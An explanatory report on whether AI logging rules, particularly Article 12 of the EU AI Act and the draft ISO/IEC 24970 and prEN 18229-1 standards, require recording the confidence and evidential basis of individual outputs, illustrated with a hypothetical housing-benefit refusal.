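# Whether AI record-keeping rules should capture the epistemic status of outputs

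## What is the epistemic status of an AI output, and what do records of AI use usually contain?

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) systems keep records about them. Some records describe a system as a whole, including its purpose, design and test results. Others are logs, which software writes automatically while a system runs, usually with one entry per event. A growing number of laws and professional rules require such records. The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires automatic logging in AI systems with uses that it lists as posing serious risks to safety or rights. Banking, medicine and policing also have record-keeping rules.

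Most of these records exist so that somebody can later reconstruct what happened, which is separate from how far anyone should have believed the output at the time. The epistemic status of an output is how certain it is, what it is based on, and whether it reports a fact, an inference or a guess. The questions for record-keeping rules are whether they now require organisations to record the epistemic status of each output and, where they do not, whether such a requirement would be useful enough to justify its cost.

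### One decision, two log entries

In a hypothetical case, a public agency uses a machine-learning system to assess claims for housing benefit, which helps people on low incomes with their rent. The system finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones. A woman applies, and the system returns "not eligible" with an estimated probability of 0.62 that this is right. The estimate is based on a two-year-old income record. An officer looks at the result and refuses the claim.

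The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions had deployed one machine-learning model and had four others in development or testing.

Here are two ways in which the agency might log the event.

| Field | Ordinary entry | Fuller entry |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March 2026, 10:42 | 3 March 2026, 10:42 |
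| Input reference | Claim 48213 | Claim 48213 |
| Model version | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Output | Not eligible | Not eligible |
| Reviewer | Officer 17 | Officer 17 |
| Confidence | (no field) | 0.62 |
| Basis | (no field) | Income record, last updated March 2024 |
| Kind of claim | (no field) | Inferred |

Six months later the woman appeals, explaining that she lost her job a year before she applied. An appeals officer can learn from the ordinary entry when the system ran, which version it was, what it returned and who reviewed the result. If the agency has kept both version 4.1 and the claim file as it stood in March, a technician may be able to run the claim again and recover what the entry leaves out. But agencies update files and retire models. Without a rerun, the entry looks the same as it would if the system had returned 0.99 based on a month-old payslip.

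The fuller entry gives the appeals officer two leads. The system estimated a 38% chance that its output was wrong, and the income record predated the job loss. The obvious next steps are to get a current payslip and to ask officer 17 why nobody got one in March. But the entry does not show whether the woman was eligible, whether 0.62 was a sound estimate, whether officer 17 saw the figure, or whether the result depended on the income record.

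*Brain API* (2026), a design for controlling what software agents may do, includes a small test of this kind. It poses six questions that an auditor might ask after the fact and checks which ones a reader could answer from the record alone. A reader could answer all six from the fuller decision record, but only two from a plain log of requests admitted or refused. This is more a consequence of the design than an experimental finding, since the plain log had no fields for the information the other four questions required. The same holds for the housing claim.

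### Confidence, evidential basis and kind of claim

The three extra fields in the fuller entry correspond to the three parts of epistemic status.

Confidence is a number or grade for how likely an output is to be correct. When only two answers are possible, a coin toss would be right half the time, so a confidence of 0.62 is much closer to chance than to certainty. Systems can produce confidence figures in several ways, some more reliable than others.

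Evidential basis means the data, documents or features (measured characteristics of a case) that an output rests on. A file name alone describes it poorly. *ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for AI in clinical coordination, gives each decision record an "evidence bundle" that lists each item's source, strength, applicability and key findings. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes a log format that includes the share of expected inputs that were present and the age of the oldest input. In the housing case, that age is the most informative part of the entry.

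Public record-keepers also worry about stale data. Public Record Office Victoria, the state archive in Victoria, Australia, wants records about expert systems (programs that apply stored knowledge to a case) to show that a decision rested on accurate and current information. The checklist in the Australian Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making Better Practice Guide* (2025) includes an item on managing the risk of outdated or unreliable data.

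An output can make three kinds of claim: observed, inferred or generated. An observed claim repeats what a source contains, such as the monthly income in the claimant's file. An inferred claim is a conclusion drawn from evidence, such as "not eligible". A generated claim is text that a model has composed without identifiable evidence. For example, if a language model drafts the refusal letter and adds that the claimant's circumstances have not changed, when nobody has checked, that statement is a generated claim.

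Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, draws finer distinctions for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by calling other software. It sorts each claim in an agent's answer by where it came from: direct output of a tool, inference from that output, analogy, an outside source, the absence of any result, or nothing at all. "Alice sent you 3 emails" is a direct report if the email search returned three. "Alice seems worried about the deadline" is an inference from what the emails contain. Basu lists "inference-as-fact", presenting an inference as though it came straight from the tool, as a separate error from made-up sources and wrong counts. A label of "verified" or "unverified" would suit the remark about Alice's worry poorly, because the inference may be sound even if the emails don't state it. The ICO's *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?*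 (2023), guidance from the UK's data-protection regulator, draws a similar line when it tells organisations to mark inferences as "statistically informed guesses rather than facts".

A single score can't capture all of this because the parts vary independently. Suppose the system also returns 0.62 for another claim, this time because two payslips from last month show different hours. The confidence is the same, but one officer needs a newer record and the other needs to find out which payslip is right. *Truth for Believable AI* (2026), which sets rules for how firmly an AI agent may word a claim, keeps confidence and source separate for a related reason. Under its rules, an agent may never state an inferred claim as a flat assertion, even in the highest confidence band.

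*The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) goes further by recording a declared confidence, a separate confidence grounded in the evidence, and the gap between them. Its records also carry summary labels such as "probable", with the warning that these labels do not establish that an output is correct. The warning applies to any scheme of this type, because the reliability of a field depends on the process used to fill it in.

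### Documentation, logs and human reasons

Records can contain information about certainty at three levels. Technical documentation describes the system's design, tests, accuracy and limits. The log describes each output. The third level records a person's reasons for acting on that output or setting it aside.

None of these records can replace the others. The housing agency's documentation might include a warning that results are unreliable when income records are more than a year old. Only the log can show that claim 48213 relied on records that old, and only officer 17's note can show whether the officer knew this and what they did about it. At the human level, the Commonwealth Ombudsman says agencies should design systems that can store the decision-maker's reasoning on matters of discretion or judgement, in a form that reviewers can understand. A printout of the outcome does not count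 as a statement of reasons, which sets out findings on the material facts, weighs the evidence and explains why the decision is preferable to the alternatives.

Epistemic status is most often missing from the log. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common logging format for AI agents. Its first version, from March 2026, has eleven mandatory fields, including the time, the agent's identity and version, the type of action and the outcome. Recording confidence or a human override is optional. Two of the mandatory fields could mislead a hasty reader. "Trust level" measures how thoroughly others have verified the agent's identity, which has no bearing on whether its output is true. An outcome of "success" means that the action completed as intended, so the log would record "success" even if the agent had wrongly refused someone housing benefit.

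This is one person's draft, and it has kept changing. The references in *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) list it at revision 11 by November 2026, alongside many competing proposals. Like Sharif, Solozobov makes confidence optional. He found more than 25 existing formats for recording automated decisions and then designed another, with fields for a confidence score, the date of the last calibration and the reason for a human override. None of these is among the format's ten always-required fields, though the reason becomes compulsory after an override. One of the existing formats Solozobov reviews, for clinical AI, does store a confidence score with each result.

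Accident investigators ask for much more than the ordinary entry contains, but mostly for information about basis. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the information that would help explain why an AI agent caused harm. The log items are the instructions given to the system, the outside information that reached it, any written reasoning it produced, its responses and actions, and details such as timestamps. The list leaves out confidence, which is understandable because an investigator already knows that something went wrong and wants to find the cause, whereas the appeals officer does not yet know whether anything went wrong.

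General records law may not require agencies to keep the confidence figure that accompanied an output. In August 2026 the US National Archives and Records Administration's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) set out which AI materials federal agencies must treat as official records. Prompts, outputs and audit trails can all qualify, depending on factors such as whether the agency relied on them in making a decision. The guidance does not mention confidence, but it allows agencies to destroy an "intermediary" record, one that serves only to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists. A screen that showed officer 17 the figure 0.62 might well count as intermediary, in which case the agency could destroy it once the refusal letter had gone out.

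### Why a system's average accuracy is not enough

An agency could object that its documentation already covers certainty. If tests show that the system is right 95% of the time, the agency might see no reason to record anything about claim 48213.

Suppose the agency tests the system on 1,000 claims. In 900 of them the records are recent and consistent, and the system gets 888 right. In the other 100 the records are old or contradictory, and it gets 62 right. Its overall accuracy is 95%, which is correct as an average but badly misleading for anyone whose records are old or contradictory.

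Real systems show this unevenness. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 50 copies of the same image classifier for each of several medical tasks, changing only the random starting values of the model's final layer. On abdominal CT scans, one design averaged 95.2% accuracy, and only two of its 50 copies differed significantly from the best on the main statistical test. Yet two copies picked at random gave different answers on about 3.65% of the scans, or roughly 320 of the 8,825 in the test set. For those scans, the answer would depend on which copy a hospital installed. The copies also made some of the same mistakes, so agreement between them did not guarantee a correct answer.

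*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes 100 models trained by the same procedure on COMPAS, a dataset used for predicting whether people will reoffend. The models all agreed about one person but split almost evenly about another. They split similarly on about one in five people in the test data. A court using any one of these models would see only that model's prediction, not the disagreement among them.

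A confidence figure on each output is meant to expose such cases, but it helps only if it is well calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matches the share of outputs that turn out correct. Suppose the system returned 0.62 on 100 claims. If later checks show that about 62 of those outputs were right, the system is well calibrated at that level. If only 45 were right, it is overconfident, and an officer who read 0.62 as "probably right" was wrong more often than not.

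Judging calibration requires many entries and their correct answers, so that a statistical test can distinguish a real gap between stated confidence and accuracy from bad luck. Calibration alone is also not enough. In the example of 1,000 claims, a system that attached 0.95 to every output would be perfectly calibrated overall, but the officer would not know which 100 claims to check.

Figures from a trial can also fail to hold in live use. The Department for Work and Pensions introduced a tool, which used no AI or machine learning, to pick out housing-benefit claims for review. In a pilot, 64% of the claims it marked as high risk involved the wrong entitlement. In live use the share was 37% in 2020-21, 34% in 2021-22 and 37% in 2022-23, according to a Guardian report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. This case is only a parallel, because the pilot figure was a rate for a whole group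 and not a confidence figure for each claim. But an official who took 64% as the chance that a flagged claim was wrong would have relied on nearly double the true rate. Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) recounts that the live figures became public because a campaign group obtained them from the department.

### Who reads the records

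Some people read a record to understand a single decision. A claimant wants to know why an agency refused her, and an appeals officer, ombudsman or court wants to know whether the refusal was sound. The National Archives and Records Administration lists protecting people's rights and enabling proper scrutiny by Congress among the purposes of federal record-keeping.

Auditors, meaning anyone who checks records independently, more often look for patterns across thousands of decisions. The National Audit Office has an evident interest in these patterns. For 37 years, successive heads of public audit have qualified their opinions on the benefits department's accounts because of the scale of fraud and error. An agency's own quality-assurance staff read logs this way to find out which kinds of claim go wrong.

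These readers need different things from the same entry. The appeals officer needs officer 17's note that "the income data looked old", which could decide the woman's appeal. The note would be almost useless to an auditor counting how many refusals that year rested on income records more than twelve months out of date, because the auditor would need a date in the same field of every entry.

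## Does the EU AI Act require anyone to record how certain an output was or what it rested on?

No article of the EU AI Act expressly requires anyone to record how confident a system was in a particular output. The Act has many rules about accuracy, but nearly all of them concern the system as a whole. Its logging rule, Article 12, applies to individual outputs, but lawyers could read its loose wording as either covering or leaving out both the system's confidence and the evidence behind the output.

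Most of the relevant duties apply only to high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product covered by Annex I, such as a lift or medical device, or helps to keep one safe. It can also be high-risk because Annex III lists its use, for example in biometrics, employment, education or access to essential services. If the housing agency were in an EU country, its system would fall under Annex III because it assesses eligibility for public assistance. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. An agency that built its own system would be both.

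The main duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The postponement covers Articles 11 to 26 but not Articles 72, 73 and 86, which have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But those three articles concern high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk were also postponed, so the articles probably have nothing to apply to before December 2027.

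The Act applies to a system already in use on the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An agency that installed version 4.1 in 2026 and did not change it could therefore wait until 2030 to comply.

| Article | Duty | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and Annex IV | Provider documents design, tests, accuracy and limits | System |
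| 12 | Provider builds in automatic logging of events | Output |
| 13 | Provider supplies instructions that cover accuracy and interpretation | System |
| 14 | Provider designs the system so that people can oversee its use | Output, but with no duty to record |
| 15 | Provider achieves and declares an appropriate level of accuracy | System |
| 18 | Provider keeps the documentation for ten years | System |
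| 19 | Provider keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | Output |
| 26 | Deployer monitors use and keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | Output |
| 72 | Provider collects and analyses data on performance in use | System, using data about outputs |
| 73 | Provider reports serious incidents | Single incident |
| 86 | Deployer explains a decision to the affected person on request | Single decision |

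### Accuracy in the documentation and instructions

Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists what the documentation must contain. The 2026 amendment did not change that list, and the original text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The requirements are thorough but cover only average performance: the provider must describe the expected quality of the output, the metrics used to measure accuracy, the expected overall accuracy, and the accuracy for particular groups of people.

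Annex IV comes closest to covering individual outputs where it requires test logs and test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. A provider could include a confidence figure for every test case, but the logs cover only testing, so they would contain nothing about claim 48213. Smaller companies may supply the Annex IV information in a simplified form.

Article 15 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* page, which incorporates the 2026 changes, lists what else the instructions must contain, including known circumstances that may affect accuracy, information to help deployers interpret outputs and, where relevant, a description of how to collect, store and interpret the logs.

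In the earlier example of 1,000 test claims, the system was much less accurate where records were old or contradictory. Article 13 would require a provider that knew this to disclose it along with the 95% accuracy figure, because the state of the records is a known circumstance that affects accuracy. The agency would therefore get a general warning, but the same instructions cover all claims, so the agency could not tell from them that the warning applies to claim 48213.

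Article 13 also requires a design transparent enough for deployers to interpret an output and use it appropriately. This supports showing the figure 0.62 on officer 17's screen. It gives weaker support for making every system produce such a figure, because the article requires information about a system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable".

### What the officer needs to see

The Act's human oversight rules come closest to requiring that somebody know how certain an output is. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that its overseers can interpret its output correctly, stay alert to the risk of over-relying on it, and disregard it in a particular case. Officer 17 could hardly do any of this if the system showed only the words "not eligible". A careful provider might well conclude that the officer also needs to see the output's confidence and the date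 of the income record.

However, *Agentic process evidence* (2026), which examines records of work by AI agents, treats logging and human oversight as separate duties. An agency could comply with Article 14 by showing the officer 0.62 on the screen and still keep no record of it.

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) nevertheless finds a firmer basis for richer records in Article 14 than in Article 12. It accepts that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty, but argues that an entry with only a time, a version number and a result would not help a regulator determine whether officer 17 could have overseen this decision effectively. This gives an agency a good reason to log what its officers saw, and product liability law may give providers other reasons. But the agency might prove that effective oversight was possible in another way, for instance by showing that the screen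 displays the confidence figure for every claim, so the argument supports better records without establishing a duty to keep them.

### What Article 12 requires, and for how long

The 2026 amendment also left the logging rule alone. The European Commission's *Article 12* page gives its three paragraphs. Paragraph 1 requires high-risk systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically over their lifetime. Paragraph 2 requires that the logging capabilities enable the recording of events relevant to three purposes:

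- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
- helping the provider to monitor the system once it is on the market
- helping the deployer to monitor the system in operation.

Paragraph 3 lists what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification systems. Providers of all other high-risk systems have to work out what to record from the purposes the logs must serve.

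Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. In the housing case, the woman appealed six months after the decision. An agency that kept logs only for the minimum period might have recently deleted the entry, while the provider would have to keep the file on average accuracy for years more. But the agency would struggle to defend six months as "appropriate" for benefit decisions if claimants often appeal later.

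### The one itemised list

Remote biometric identification means recognising people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their biometric data with a database. A common example is matching faces from a camera against a watchlist. The log of such a system must contain at least the following:

- the start and end of each use
- the reference database that the system checked
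- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

The Act's only itemised list requires a record of the database and the matching input, which are part of what an output rested on. It does not require a record of the match score.

This omission is surprising because face-recognition software generally scores how similar the camera image is to each stored face and returns the faces that score above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.80 and the system returns one match at 0.81 and another at 0.98, entries with only the minimum contents would not show the difference. An auditor could not tell from them whether wrong matches cluster just above the threshold, which would be a reason to raise it. A technician with the image and the database could rerun the comparison, but the minimum contents do not include the software version or the state of the database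 that day, so the new score might differ.

The Act relies on people to catch weak matches. Article 14(5) bars the deployer from acting on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The log must identify them, but it need not show what they saw or whether they had doubts. EU or national law may waive the two-person requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum if the requirement is deemed disproportionate. The log might then contain neither a score nor the name of a second verifier.

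This list is a minimum, and paragraph 2 applies to biometric systems as well, so the list's omission of confidence scores does not settle whether paragraph 2 requires other high-risk systems to record them. The omission is some evidence that it does not, because lawmakers specified the contents of a log for the systems in which scores are perhaps most familiar and still left the score out. But the list also omits the name of the person whom the system identified, and nobody would conclude that a log of face matches can leave that out.

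A non-binding guide to logging from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), includes a worked example for a face-recognition system that records attendance at work. The suggested log contains the four statutory items and several others, including the confidence level of each identification. The guide's general list of common log contents also includes the source of the input data and "quality metrics" for the results, such as accuracy. But AESIA does not treat confidence as standard. Its example log for an insulin-dosing system has the dose, the patient's glucose levels before and after, and any alerts, but no field for the system's confidence in the dose.

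### Whether confidence counts as part of an event

For the housing system, the answer depends on what "events" means in Article 12(2).

On a narrow reading, an event is something that happened, such as the system returning "not eligible" at 10:42 or officer 17 refusing the claim. The figure 0.62 is a property of the output, so under this reading the ordinary log entry complies without it. The rest of the Act offers some support for this, because the lawmakers explicitly required information about accuracy in Articles 13 and 15 but did not mention it in Article 12.

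People building compliance tools and logging systems seem to follow something like the narrow reading. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in compliance with the Act, treats six log fields as mandatory: the system's ID, a timestamp, an input reference, the output, the operator's ID and any risk flags. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that set up software to inspect the inputs, outputs, response times, text volumes and costs of its AI workflows. The assessment found that this partly met Article 12. The remaining gap it listed was that the logs did not identify individual human reviewers, though the Act requires them to do so only for remote biometric identification. It did not list missing confidence figures as a gap.

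A useful log entry always contains more than the fact that something happened. "The system returned an output" would be worthless without the output, and the biometric list includes a database and an input image, neither of which is an event. So, contrary to the narrow reading, the word "event" cannot by itself exclude a confidence score of 0.62. Whether the score should be logged depends on whether it is relevant to the purposes in Article 12(2).

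The broad reading starts from those purposes. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows this definition unchanged. Someone wrongly refused housing benefit could lose their home, and the system estimated a 38% chance of error. On this reading, such an output is relevant to identifying risk, so the system must be able to log the low confidence.

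One doubtful output does not by itself make a system risky under Article 12(2). The article refers to risk in the sense of Article 79(1), a concept from product-safety law that means a danger to health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's intended use. A system that gives a hard case a low score and passes it to an officer is arguably working as it should.

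A single refusal with low confidence may be unremarkable. But suppose the share of refusals with confidence below 0.70 rises from 5% to 20% in three months because the agency's income data has stopped updating. This could well be a situation in which the system presents a risk in the product-safety sense. The agency would have trouble spotting it early unless the log recorded the confidence, or the age of the income record, for each claim. The risk purpose therefore supports logging these details.

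The provider's monitoring purpose gives less support. To find out whether the system is still accurate, the provider mainly needs to know how decisions turned out, such as how many refusals were overturned on appeal. It needs the original confidence figures only if it also wants to check their calibration.

The strongest support for the broad reading is the deployer's monitoring purpose. Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor the system on the basis of the instructions for use. If the instructions warn that results are unreliable when income records are more than a year old, the agency cannot check how often officers relied on such results without a log of each record's age. If the instructions require the agency to send every output with confidence below 0.70 to a senior officer, it cannot check compliance without the confidence figures. Article 26(4) also requires a deployer with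 control over the input data to ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. An agency would find it hard to show this for claim 48213 without knowing that the income record was two years old.

The log's content therefore depends partly on what the provider chose to write. If the provider sets no confidence threshold, the deployer has none to monitor. The provider has less freedom to say nothing about stale data, because Article 13 requires it to disclose circumstances it knows affect accuracy.

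Even the broad reading does not create a general duty to record confidence. Article 12 concerns what a system can record, and no article requires a system to calculate a confidence figure. If the housing system returned only "not eligible", there would be no figure to log. A provider that feared what its scores might reveal could stop producing them, but it would then have to show that officers could still interpret the output properly.

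The broad reading also needs a limit, since almost any internal detail of a system could bear on risk. The Act provides a vague one by requiring a level of traceability appropriate to the system's intended purpose. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, gives a procedure for applying this standard. The provider lists the situations that could lead to a risk, asks its developers whether existing logs would reveal the events behind each one, and weighs the benefits and drawbacks of logging anything new.

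The Act's text and purposes together best support a conditional duty. If the provider's risk assessment or instructions identify low confidence or old data as a source of error, the system should be able to log that factor for each output. Otherwise, an ordinary log entry probably complies. The case for logging what an output rested on is stronger than the case for logging confidence, because the Act's list for biometric systems includes it and every system has input data, while some produce no confidence score.

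Regulators have yet to test this interpretation, since the duty has not started. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only which systems are high-risk and leave the requirements to later guidelines. The amended Act requires those later guidelines to cover Article 12, so the Commission could settle the matter there. Technical standards, still in draft, may also add some detail.

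### The case that ordinary logs fall short

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues for a much stricter reading of Article 12. Current logs typically record inputs, outputs, timestamps, calls to other software, model versions and errors. The paper argues that such logs do not satisfy the Act where people and AI systems share high-risk work, because many serious failures arise in their interactions. For example, it may be unclear who had the authority to decide, or a reviewer may not really have reviewed anything.

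The paper calls the missing information the "interaction-trace gap" and proposes a minimum set of records to fill it. These cover transfers of authority, the system's declared and actual roles, points of human oversight, attempts to repair misunderstandings, "grounding signals", and who owned the final decision. In the housing case, such a log might show that officer 17 was formally responsible for the refusal but that the system had made the decision in practice.

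None of the six items is a confidence figure. Grounding signals might record the evidence an output rested on, since engineers often use "grounding" to mean tying an answer to its sources. But in the study of conversation, where "repair" is also a standard term, "grounding" means establishing that two parties understand each other, and a record of that would show little about what the output rested on.

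One of the paper's two illustrations concerns the evidential basis of an output. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable because its chatbot had told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy page ruled out. An ordinary log would contain the customer's question and the chatbot's answer. It would not necessarily show whether the chatbot had misread the policy or composed the answer without consulting it, and these faults need different remedies. The case arose outside the EU, and a chatbot for airline customers would not normally be high-risk, so the case illustrates a weakness of ordinary logs but does not help interpret Article 12.

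The paper's other example is an invented hiring process. The paper's legal conclusion goes further than its evidence supports, because Article 12(2) sets purposes for logging but no standard of completeness. But lawyers may share some of the paper's dissatisfaction with logs that record only inputs and outputs. *AIReg-Bench* (2025), which tests how well language models assess compliance with the Act, had legal experts comment on samples of technical documentation. Their most common complaint under Article 12 was that systems did not log the intermediate steps of their decisions. This finding comes from a summary of the comments by a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it is only a rough guide to what the experts thought. Logging intermediate steps would help show how the housing system got from an income record to "not eligible", which again concerns what the output rested on more than how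 certain it was.

### After the decision

Article 72 requires providers to collect, document and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life. The analysis concerns the whole system, but much of the data comes from individual outputs, so a monitoring plan could call for confidence figures and the outcomes to compare them with. The Commission must publish guidance on these plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027. It could suggest such comparisons in the template without any change in the law, but the guidance will carry less weight than the binding template required by the 2024 text. The monitoring duty excludes sensitive operational data from law-enforcement deployers, which could leave the provider of a police face-recognition system with little information about whether its matches were correct.

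Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The provider must normally report an incident within 15 days of learning of it, and then investigate. Before informing the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This restriction helps keep it possible to rerun the case and recover a confidence figure that nobody logged. However, the agency can still update the claim file, and a rerun on new income data could produce a different result.

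Article 86 is the only duty a claimant could use directly. A person whom a decision significantly and adversely affects can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This covers nearly all Annex III uses, including public benefits. The income record would surely be a main element of the refusal, so the woman could expect the explanation to cover it. Her claim to the figure of 0.62 is weaker. She could argue that nobody can understand the system's role without knowing how uncertain its output was, but the article does not mention certainty. It also does not require the agency to create or keep any record for the explanation. If she asked after the agency had deleted the log, the explanation would depend on whatever else remained in the file.

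### General-purpose models

General-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies often build them into their own products. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required their providers to document how they trained and tested each model and to inform companies that build on it about its capabilities and limits. For models that pose systemic risks, Article 55 adds duties that include evaluating the model and tracking and reporting serious incidents. Neither article requires providers to log ordinary outputs.

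Article 50 does require providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the outputs as artificially generated. Providers of older systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The mark identifies where the content came from but doesn't show what kind of claim it makes. If a language model drafted the housing refusal letter, the same mark would cover a sentence that repeated the income file and one that the model had made up.

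If the agency's system used a general-purpose model to assess claims, Article 12 would apply to the system as a whole. The system's provider might then need the model's developer to supply a score for each answer, or details of the documents behind it. Article 25(4) requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply, and the 2026 regulation explicitly added AI models to this rule. But the agreement has to cover only what compliance requires, so on the narrow reading of Article 12, the developer could decline to supply scores.

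Where one company develops both the model and the system, the EU's AI Office is usually the supervisor. It can order the company to keep all the data and documents the Office considers necessary for checking compliance, which could preserve logs beyond six months. But the order would not recover a confidence figure that the system never logged.

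## Do the technical standards for AI logging ask for confidence or basis?

The public clauses of the two draft standards on AI logging allow a log entry to include a confidence figure but don't require one. Both drafts give somewhat firmer support for recording what an output was based on. However, the clauses that specify what to log are available only in the full drafts, which standards bodies sell.

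### Why standards will shape most logs

Article 12 requires providers to build systems that can log events relevant to risk and monitoring, but an engineer working on the housing system needs something closer to a list of fields. The AI Act leaves such detail to harmonised standards, which the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request. In its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), the Commission requests standards in ten areas, including record-keeping through logging.

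Harmonised standards are voluntary, but once the Official Journal cites one, a high-risk system that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. A provider that does not follow the standard has to prove compliance by other means. Most providers will therefore probably log what the standard requires and treat anything more as optional. If the standard does not require confidence figures, an authority that wanted them would have to argue that a provider had breached Article 12 despite following the standard.

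The Commission can object before that happens. According to its *General FAQ*, it reviews each published standard and puts it forward for citation only if the text accurately reflects the Act. A related standard on quality management has already passed this review. Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the date it took effect.

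*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, set out what a logging standard should contain. It accepted that no general standard could list every event for every AI system, but said a standard could still set a minimum. That minimum would consist of generic items, such as timestamps, versions and user decisions, and AI-specific items, such as information about the machine-learning model. Confidence would fit among the AI-specific items, but the brief does not name it. The brief also warned that a document containing only recommendations cannot give a presumption of compliance, so it matters legally whether a standard requires something or only suggests it.

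An early European proposal, which appears in BSI's *AI system logging*, was for a common machine-readable format that would give every provider's logs the same structure and meanings. Designing such a format would have meant deciding whether it needed a confidence field. The later international draft offers a data structure only as an example and lets each provider document its own.

### Two drafts and their timetable

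The international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, covers the engineering of logs for AI systems anywhere in the world. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, applies that engineering to the AI Act. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the presumption of compliance depends on the European draft's mapping to the Act. prEN 18229-1 also cites ISO/IEC 24970 as a document whose content can form part of the European requirements, so a provider may need both.

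Neither text was finished in June 2026, when Smith reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had just become a final draft. Later listings differ on its status. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body, already uses the title "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", while StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still lists it as a final draft. The public text dates from November 2025, and the committee may have changed it after voting closed in February 2026.

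The European draft is further behind. It went out for comment and a vote on 28 May 2026, and the Serbian standards body, ISS, lists 27 July as the closing date in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The Commission had wanted the standards by August 2025. CEN and CENELEC later aimed for the end of 2026, but iTeh, a company that sells standards, gives a publication date of 30 May 2027 in its own *AI trustworthiness framework* listing. That would leave providers of Annex III systems about six months before their duties begin.

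The rush could affect what goes into the logs. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure under which a draft that does well at the comment stage skips the final vote, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version. The procedure appears to cover the logging draft. If it does, anyone who asked for a confidence field in summer 2026 may have to wait for a second edition.

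### What ISO/IEC 24970 puts in a log entry

iTeh's free sample of *Artificial intelligence* runs from Clause 1 to the beginning of Clause 6.2 and describes five parts that a log entry can have. An entry for the housing claim might look like this.

| Part of the entry | Possible content for claim 48213 |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | 3 March 2026, 10:42 |
| Source identifier | Eligibility model, version 4.1 |
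| Event code | Inference event |
| Payload | "Not eligible", 0.62, income record of March 2024 |
| Severity indicator | Routine |

The payload is the core data of the entry. The draft's examples include input features, output values and "contextual metadata", so both the confidence figure and the date of the income record would fit. But the draft says only that an entry "can" include these parts. In standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility, so a payload containing only "not eligible" would be consistent with this clause.

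The severity indicator grades how important an event is, so that staff can filter entries and set alerts. It does not replace a confidence score. If a provider set it to "high" whenever confidence fell below 0.70, an appeals officer could see that something had raised an alert but not how doubtful the result was.

Annotations, which are also optional, are another possible place to record confidence or basis. The draft describes them as notes that people or software add to a log to describe the system's behaviour, flag anomalies or help readers interpret it. Officer 17's remark that the income data looked old would qualify, and so would a label marking "not eligible" as an inference.

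The draft is a little firmer about basis. It lists the retrieval and use of stored data among the things a system can log, which would cover the housing system fetching the income record. It also requires logging functions to make connections between events traceable, if this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. Where all those conditions hold, a reader should be able to trace the refusal to the output and the output to the record behind it. This is the closest the public clauses come to requiring a record of what an output was based on.

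### Triggers for logging

Clause 7 deals with triggers, the conditions that cause a system to write an entry. Its text is not in the free sample, but the contents list and iTeh's overview show what it covers:

- **Operation:** software errors, outlier inputs, potential attacks, users' requests and their outcomes, and the transmission of user information
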